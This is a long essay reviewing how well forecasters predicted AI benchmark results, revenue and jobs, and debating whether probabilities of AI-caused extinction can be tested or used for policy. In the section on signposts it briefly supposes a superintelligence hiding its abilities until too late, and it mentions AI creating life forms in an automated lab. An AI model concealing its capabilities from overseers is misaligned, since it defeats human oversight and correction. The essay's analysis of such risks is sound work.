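Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions also included short-term ones, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 169 participants' forecasts. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

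| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought the actual results were unlikely, but the experts' forecasts were closer every time. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the other group's forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

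The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. That makes them much weaker evidence of a bad forecasting method than four independent results would be. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

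The participants could have learned from an earlier contest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best MATH score a year ahead. They expected about 13%, but the best system reached 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best in his contests, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. A year later, machine-learning researchers were giving more realistic probabilities, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

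Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts did better on AI, but questions like those on climate technology probably cancelled out that advantage in the average. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the tie partly reflects which topics the organisers chose.

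Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about third from the bottom in a group of 100. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or numbers that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

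### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore gives no reason to prefer the experts' higher extinction estimates or the superforecasters' lower ones.

It also can't rule out a real connection between skill and beliefs about risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the differences between people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a group of 169. The AI questions, which matter most here, were a small part of the 38 and largely depended on the same trend.

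According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), Tetlock's long study of political experts found that forecasts were less accurate for events further in the future, but the study had no data on whether forecasts beyond three to five years are futile. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

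### First answers from LEAP

Early results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, also came in above the forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14%, but GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. The institute notes that the final figure for 2026 can't now be lower than 33%.

The set has only 15 problems, so the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, three fewer than the five (33%) that GPT-5.2 got. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number that at least one AI could solve from three to five. The jump from 7% for the best earlier model to 33% exaggerates how far AI as a whole had advanced.

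The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, the horizon would grow from there to 3.5 hours in about five weeks. The forecasts are almost certainly too low, although the question doesn't resolve until the end of December.

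### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, twice. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that by the end of 2025, AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, two years of events in the scenario would take about three years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got 65% by sorting 15 numerical predictions into categories and combining the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84% of the predicted pace. They grouped the predictions because seven of them concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, and they didn't want it to dominate a grade meant to reflect what AI can do.

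Assessments of the forecast also depended on which scores were used. In the scenario, agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland counted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best actual result, which is less than a fifth of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80% for the same model in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and finds the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores came from letting a model produce several answers and choosing among them.

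Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the scenario's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure seems a fairer grade for the forecast, since readers saw that graph, though the higher one is more useful for judging whether the model works.

OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as the scenario had predicted. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up research, partly because METR's first productivity trial, published after the scenario, led the AI Futures Project to lower its estimate of the initial speedup. In the comments, the group conceded that this revision arguably makes the grade too harsh.

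In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, with Kokotajlo using 75%. But it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from the calculation, so comparing the two estimates isn't enough to conclude that progress sped up. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the scenario's biggest error concerned public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey the group used. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. The scenario's prediction that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind was about right.

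Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace isn't very surprising, since the scenario was faster than its authors' own median forecasts. The result is disappointing if 2027 is treated as their firm prediction, but it also counts against the view that nothing of the kind would happen this decade.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey from the beginning of 2025 in which 421 people forecast both test scores and AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most of them found the survey through the newsletter and posts of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

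| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
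| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were fairly accurate on two of the benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The last error may come from flaws in the benchmark rather than a misjudgment of the models' ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that hadn't seen the answers in training would struggle to score much above 84%.

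The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Many participants also underestimated growth. They assumed revenue would triple at most, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling from the companies' actual revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have brought it to only $19 billion. Public concern rose far less than expected.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five tests than those who expected them later. The difference could be chance, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show which group has the better view of the 2030s.

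### Dates that keep moving

Forecasts about the distant future can't be scored yet, but we can see whether forecasters keep changing their minds. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers estimated the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Grace and colleagues report the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, which came after the release of ChatGPT.

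If forecasters used all the available evidence, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expected to believe in an earlier date next year would adopt it now. The researchers' three revisions were all towards earlier dates, but this is weak evidence of bias. Three coin tosses all land on the same side one time in four, the first revision was by a single year, and different people answered each round.

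The 2016 survey included smaller milestones, and some of the predicted dates have since passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out that these milestones would eventually show how reliable the experts were. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in about 2026, and ChatGPT could write a respectable one at the end of 2022. But they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was much too early.

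Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. In 2020 the site's users thought it was about 50 years away. By December 2024 their median forecast was 2031, according to a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) records a later date, July 2033, in early 2026. By late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032. Over the same few months, the forecast for a separate question about "weakly general" AI moved from February to August 2028. It was still about two years away after half a year of rapid progress in coding.

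The wording of the questions explains some of this. To count as general AI on Metaculus, a system must pass a long conversation test and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. For the weaker milestone, a single system must pass several tests, including learning the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster who is very impressed by coding agents could still move both dates later because nobody is building a system to meet these conditions.

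Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have also moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Within four months, Kokotajlo had moved his own date earlier by about a year and a half. The evidence did change, so frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves, but a forecast that can move by several years within months shouldn't carry much weight in a decision that depends on the exact year.

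### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast about AI and a profession in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten years, a period that ended in 2026.

Radiologists are still in demand. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (Mousa, 2025). The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

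His correction separates two claims that his original statement combined. On some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular abnormality on one type of scan, software did match specialists within ten years. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and deal with unusual cases, and cheaper scans bring more patients. The advice to stop training radiologists was justified only if reading images was nearly the whole job and demand stayed fixed, and a hospital that had followed it would now be short of staff.

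### What Frey and Osborne claimed

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. Many news reports turned this into a prediction that almost half of all jobs would disappear. American employment has since risen by about 20 million.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is the share of workers in occupations that their model gave a probability above 70% of being automatable. To build the model, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on what computers could in principle do given enough data. They then trained the model on those labels, using nine measures of how much each job needs things like dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne thought the jobs above 70% could be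 automated "perhaps" within a decade or two, but said explicitly that they were not estimating how many actually would be, which would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance, among other things.

The paper therefore can't be wrong in the way its critics often claim, but its success has been limited. The labels came from people who knew about computers rather than the 70 occupations they were judging. The method also treats each occupation as a single unit. Economists working for the OECD, who looked at the different tasks that individual workers do, put only 9% of jobs at high risk. For programming, the ranking looks fairly good so far. The model gave computer programmers a 48% chance of being automatable and application developers 4%. Since then, the number of programmers in the narrow official sense has fallen steeply, while the number of developers has held up.

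### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked whether such errors were typical. They collected 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onward, of when AI would reach human level. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. Experts' predictions differed from each other by decades, and were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

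Most of the 95 dates were still in the future, so the study mainly shows that experts disagreed, not how wrong they were. But if experts disagree by decades, most of them must be wrong by many years. One reason, according to Armstrong and Sotala, is that people become good at judging things when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, and predicting human-level AI allows neither. Annual test scores do provide feedback, which may be why machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's contests improved after one year.

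Recent predictions of this kind have failed too. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. The same list includes two other forecasters who were wrong. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and the other was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AI would meet a definition of AGI based on proving theorems.

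### Are test scores predicted too late and effects on work too early?

Across these cases, AI's test scores seem to have risen faster than people predicted, while its effects on work seem to have come more slowly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly said that models become impressive as fast as people who expect rapid progress predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thought the 2025 survey largely supported him, with revenue as a possible exception. The table sorts the main cases.

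| | Happened sooner than predicted | About right | Happened later than predicted, or not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and abilities | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench, OSWorld, history essays | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified, folding laundry, chess, a Millennium Prize problem, "smarter than any single human" |
| Effects outside the laboratory | AI companies' revenue | | Replacing radiologists, Amodei's 90% of code, the speed-up expected in METR's first trial, public concern |

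The summary fits most cases, but the forecasts in the two rows mostly come from different kinds of people. Nearly all the forecasts in the top left are medians from tournaments and panels, while many of the failures on the right are bold statements by individuals. Individuals who made bold claims about AI's abilities, such as Simon and Musk, were also too early. The apparent difference between tests and work could therefore largely be a difference between cautious groups and confident individuals.

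METR's trial is good evidence against that explanation, because its economists and machine-learning experts were a panel with money at stake, and they still expected a large speed-up when the result was a slowdown. The 2025 survey is better evidence, since the same people answered every question, and it doesn't support a simple rule. Its participants slightly underestimated test results overall, greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. None of its questions was about jobs. Almost no panel forecast about AI and employment has reached its target date, so the claim that such forecasts predict change too early rests mainly on the example of radiologists and on a misreading of Frey and Osborne.

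The cases on the left aren't a fair sample either. People write forecasting questions about tests that current AI fails but that researchers are working hard on, which are the tests AI is most likely to pass soon. Many questions are also about the best score so far, which can rise but never fall.

The remaining forecasts are a biased sample, because people tend to quote the famous ones. A prediction that radiologists would slowly adopt better software would have been right, but nobody would quote it. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, noticed a similar bias in arguments about long-range forecasting. Writers who think such forecasting works cite old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics cite embarrassing ones.

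Grading every prediction on a list made in advance avoids this. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of the predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions came without probabilities, so it is hard to judge the 48% hit rate, which would be excellent if the predicted events had seemed unlikely and poor if they had seemed very likely.

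Whether a forecast looks accurate can also depend on when it is graded. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examined a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and found AI revenue well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year, with OpenAI and Anthropic together at roughly $45 billion in the spring. By August, Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion. If those reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue passed Aschenbrenner's figure within months.

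The tournament's questions for 2030 include AGI and labour-force participation in OECD countries. The forecasters who answered them also underestimated AI's performance on MATH and the Olympiad, so the results will allow a direct comparison between their forecasts of what AI can do and of how many people work.

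## Can a probability of extinction be tested?

Forecasters can check a predicted test score against the result within a year or so, but they can't check a probability of extinction in the same way. Some critics conclude that such probabilities are useless. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, makes the fullest case for this view. When they reissued it there in autumn 2026, they added an introduction to make clear that they aren't against forecasting. Narayanan advises LEAP, for example. They object only to probabilities of existential risk from AI, because no validated method produces them.

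### Where a probability comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory that the forecaster and the sceptic both trust, or good judgement.

Estimating a probability from frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases, like the accidents that car insurers use. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

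A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a human civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular way. Scientists can therefore extrapolate to estimate how often the largest impacts occur, and use physics to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Whether AI kills everyone depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a tested theory of those.

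That leaves forecasters to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more, even after months of discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe people out by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

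### Why scores don't help much

If humanity survives this century, Brier scores will barely separate a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.4% chance from one who gave it 3%, roughly the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament. The first would score 0.000016 and the second 0.0009. People often trust a forecaster's judgement because of a good record, but these scores would give them little reason to trust one over the other.

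One forecast put the probability of survival at 99.6% and the other at 97%, so a century of survival favours the lower forecast of extinction by a factor of only 0.996/0.97, or 1.03. The evidence would favour it by 20 to 1 only after about 113 such centuries. If extinction occurs, the higher forecast was better, but nobody will be left to work out the scores. A forecast of zero will therefore have the best score whenever anyone can work it out.

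Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that you couldn't tell from forecasters' records on other questions which of them exaggerate rare risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on one question in a hundred. On such a question, with true probability *p*, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − *p*)², which is never more than 0.0001. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster had the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

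Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and by a rough calculation it would take about 100,000 questions to tell them apart under either scoring rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. That is still far more than the tournament's 38 resolved questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable".

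They have a better argument when they doubt that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it. Similarly, a good record on a thousand rare floods and coups would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting what a superintelligence might do.

Researchers have also tried rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers, which avoids the wait for an outcome. In tests on subjects such as Covid-19 policy, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method works if thinking harder brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will answer. On AI extinction, however, forecasters could guess each other's answers by repeating the medians from the 2022 tournament.

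### From a doubtful number to a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should give people reasons they could accept before restricting their freedom, and that a probability the forecaster can't explain isn't such a reason. They also worry that officials could see even a small probability as justifying almost anything, including a ban on AI development, since a 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people equals 83 million expected deaths. They want governments to reject such restrictions and choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

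A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting development is unnecessary, let alone that it would probably increase the risk, as they claim. The reader agreed that a policy should do good if the risk is negligible, but thought it should also do good if the risk is high. This seems right, because the essay's strong reasons to distrust an estimate of 10% are equally good reasons to distrust an estimate of 0.01%.

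Harford doubts that even an accurate probability of extinction would be much use. He gives the example of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect and still useless, because the company hadn't seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. He suspects that swapping estimates of p(doom) may be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI.

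The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more suspicious of the forecasters. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she advises people to ask who is making a prediction, who benefits if others believe it, and what evidence supports it. Her own example, a more than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, shows why this is good advice, since it appears to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. Her other claims are less convincing. She describes predictions as "closer to veiled commands" than to descriptions (Warburton, *The best books on Prophecy*), but a prediction can be both. Jurkovic wanted his letter to bring about a slowdown, but he could still be right about what happens without one.

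Véliz also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could would already have the knowledge. This rules out describing a discovery in advance, but forecasters can still estimate how likely one is. They did so quite well when they predicted AI's 2025 score on very hard mathematics problems.

### Deciding anyway

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) defends giving probabilities to events that don't repeat, such as a Mars landing before 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle. In *Allegedly Unique Events* (Marginal Revolution, 2019), the economist Alex Tabarrok asks whether people who refuse to put a probability on nuclear war really believe it was no more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis than after Washington and Moscow set up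 a hotline. He adds, following Philip Tetlock, that we can test whether forecasters have any skill at predicting events that others call unique.

Refusing to give a number also doesn't remove the need to decide. A government that lets a company train a more powerful model is acting as if the risk were low enough, even if no official has written down a figure. It may not need an exact one. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and we value each of 8.3 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure that US regulators use. If *p* is the probability of extinction without the measure, the measure is worth its cost when

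0.1 × *p* × 8.3 billion × $10 million > cost

| Cost of the measure | Worth it if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.0012% |
| $10 trillion | 0.12% |
| $100 trillion (a little under a year of world output) | 1.2% |

People who put the risk at 0.38% and people who put it at 3% should both support the first two measures and disagree only about the third. Someone who puts it at one in a million should reject all three. A small probability can therefore justify substantial precaution, and the difference between experts and superforecasters matters less than it appears to.

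The weak point is the assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth, which is another guess. If restricting AI increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no value of *p* could justify it on these grounds. Another reader of their essay pointed out that even the risk without the measure is hard to define. With asteroids, we can estimate the risk before asking how much a deflection mission would reduce it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they are told, so it's unclear how much safety work to include in the baseline.

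Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests keeping ignorance separate from chance. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and only two are known to be blank. Lohn calls the 1/6 your Belief in a star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, the share of sides that could still have a star.

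An expert who gives AI extinction a 25% chance might have strong evidence on both sides, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%, or hardly any evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Because the 25% figure doesn't distinguish these cases, Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is for and against extinction. The answers would show how little anyone knows, but a range from 0.1% to 99.7% doesn't help much with choosing a policy.

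### Smaller harms and signposts

Forecasters might be scored on smaller disasters, like those in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, if they can't be scored on extinction. But the essay *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* warns against extrapolating from small disasters to extinction. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people fear. Scores on smaller disasters could still show which forecasters understand how AI goes wrong, even if those scores can't measure the risk of extinction.

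Signposts are events that forecasters agree in advance should change their minds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The same article compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's plan to send people to Mars, which anyone can check by asking whether he has a working vehicle or a lander. Some routes to extinction allow similar questions. Nate Soares suggests that AI might create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and usually fails if one piece is out of place. Long before 2036, researchers can test whether AI can do any of this with harmless organisms.

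Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the research organisation RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all rely on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). But he and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to extinction. They could not rule out extinction, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. If AI starts to overcome those constraints, there would be more reason to worry, whatever probability of extinction people started with.

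Signposts also have limits. Resolving the cruxes that the concerned group and the sceptics found in 2023 would have narrowed their disagreement only a little, and a superintelligence that hid its abilities might show none of the signposts until it was too late.

### A bet on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet about extinction (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, even if they have lost all their power to AI. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* explains that the optimist has to pay first because the pessimist couldn't collect after the end of the world. Caplan has since made a second bet, with Greg Colburn.

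The $100 doubles in just under 13 years, so Caplan earns about 5.5% a year above inflation. In the comments on the 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

His question shows why the bet reveals so little about how probable either man thought doom was. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation. He would owe $147 in 2030 if the world survived and nothing if it didn't. Under the bet he owes $200 if the world survives, and also nothing if it doesn't, so he should have preferred the bank however likely he thought doom was. If Caplan would otherwise have saved his $100 at 2%, he would have $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and neither sum would be useful to him if the world had ended. He should therefore take the bet at any probability of doom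 short of certainty, if he trusts Yudkowsky to pay. Caplan himself called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Yudkowsky's beliefs about doom matter more to the bet if he couldn't borrow elsewhere. If he also valued a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, the bet would suit him only if he thought doom by 2030 was more than 50% likely, because only then would he expect to repay less than $100 on average. But he had another motive. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, including one against a computer beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world, and stressed that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. At $100, the bet was also small enough to make as a joke.

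A commenter described a bet that comes much closer to testing Yudkowsky's central claim, that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would kill everyone. The commenter said they had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that he must pay them $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates such an AI and the world survives. If his claim is wrong, people will therefore be alive to collect. Ignoring interest, the bet is worthwhile for Yudkowsky if he gives that outcome less than a 1% chance. It isn't a loan, because he owes nothing if nobody builds such an AI.

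### What survival to 2030 would show

Suppose you trust a forecaster and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic puts the risk at zero. If humanity is still here and in control at the end of 2030, you should trust the forecaster less, by an amount that depends on the risk they expected by then. The table uses the earlier conversions of ten-year forecasts, which assume the same risk every year.

| Forecast | Risk by the end of 2030 | Trust in the forecast after survival (50% before) |
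|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 50% | 33% |
| Soares | 26% | 43% |
| Turner | 16% | 46% |
| Hubinger | 4.4% | 49% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.02% | 50% |

Survival to 2030 would be strong evidence against only Jurkovic's forecast, and only if nobody had substantially slowed AI development. He hasn't defined "substantial", so people may disagree about whether pauses like OpenAI's in 2026 are enough. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Coxon gave a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, though this may be a repeat of Hubinger's figure. If Coxon did say it, and you started with 50% trust in him, survival would lower that to 47%. Survival to 2030 can't show whether undated estimates such as Irving's are right.

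AI's capabilities by then will be better evidence than survival alone. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2030, people who expected one by then were wrong about the date, but we will have learned little about how dangerous it would be. If one has existed for several years without harming anyone, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had given such an AI a 95% chance of killing everyone in that time would have given this outcome only 5%, while a sceptic would have expected it. Hubinger might have been less surprised, because a 10% risk over ten years could reflect a belief that such an AI is very likely to arrive but will probably be safe.
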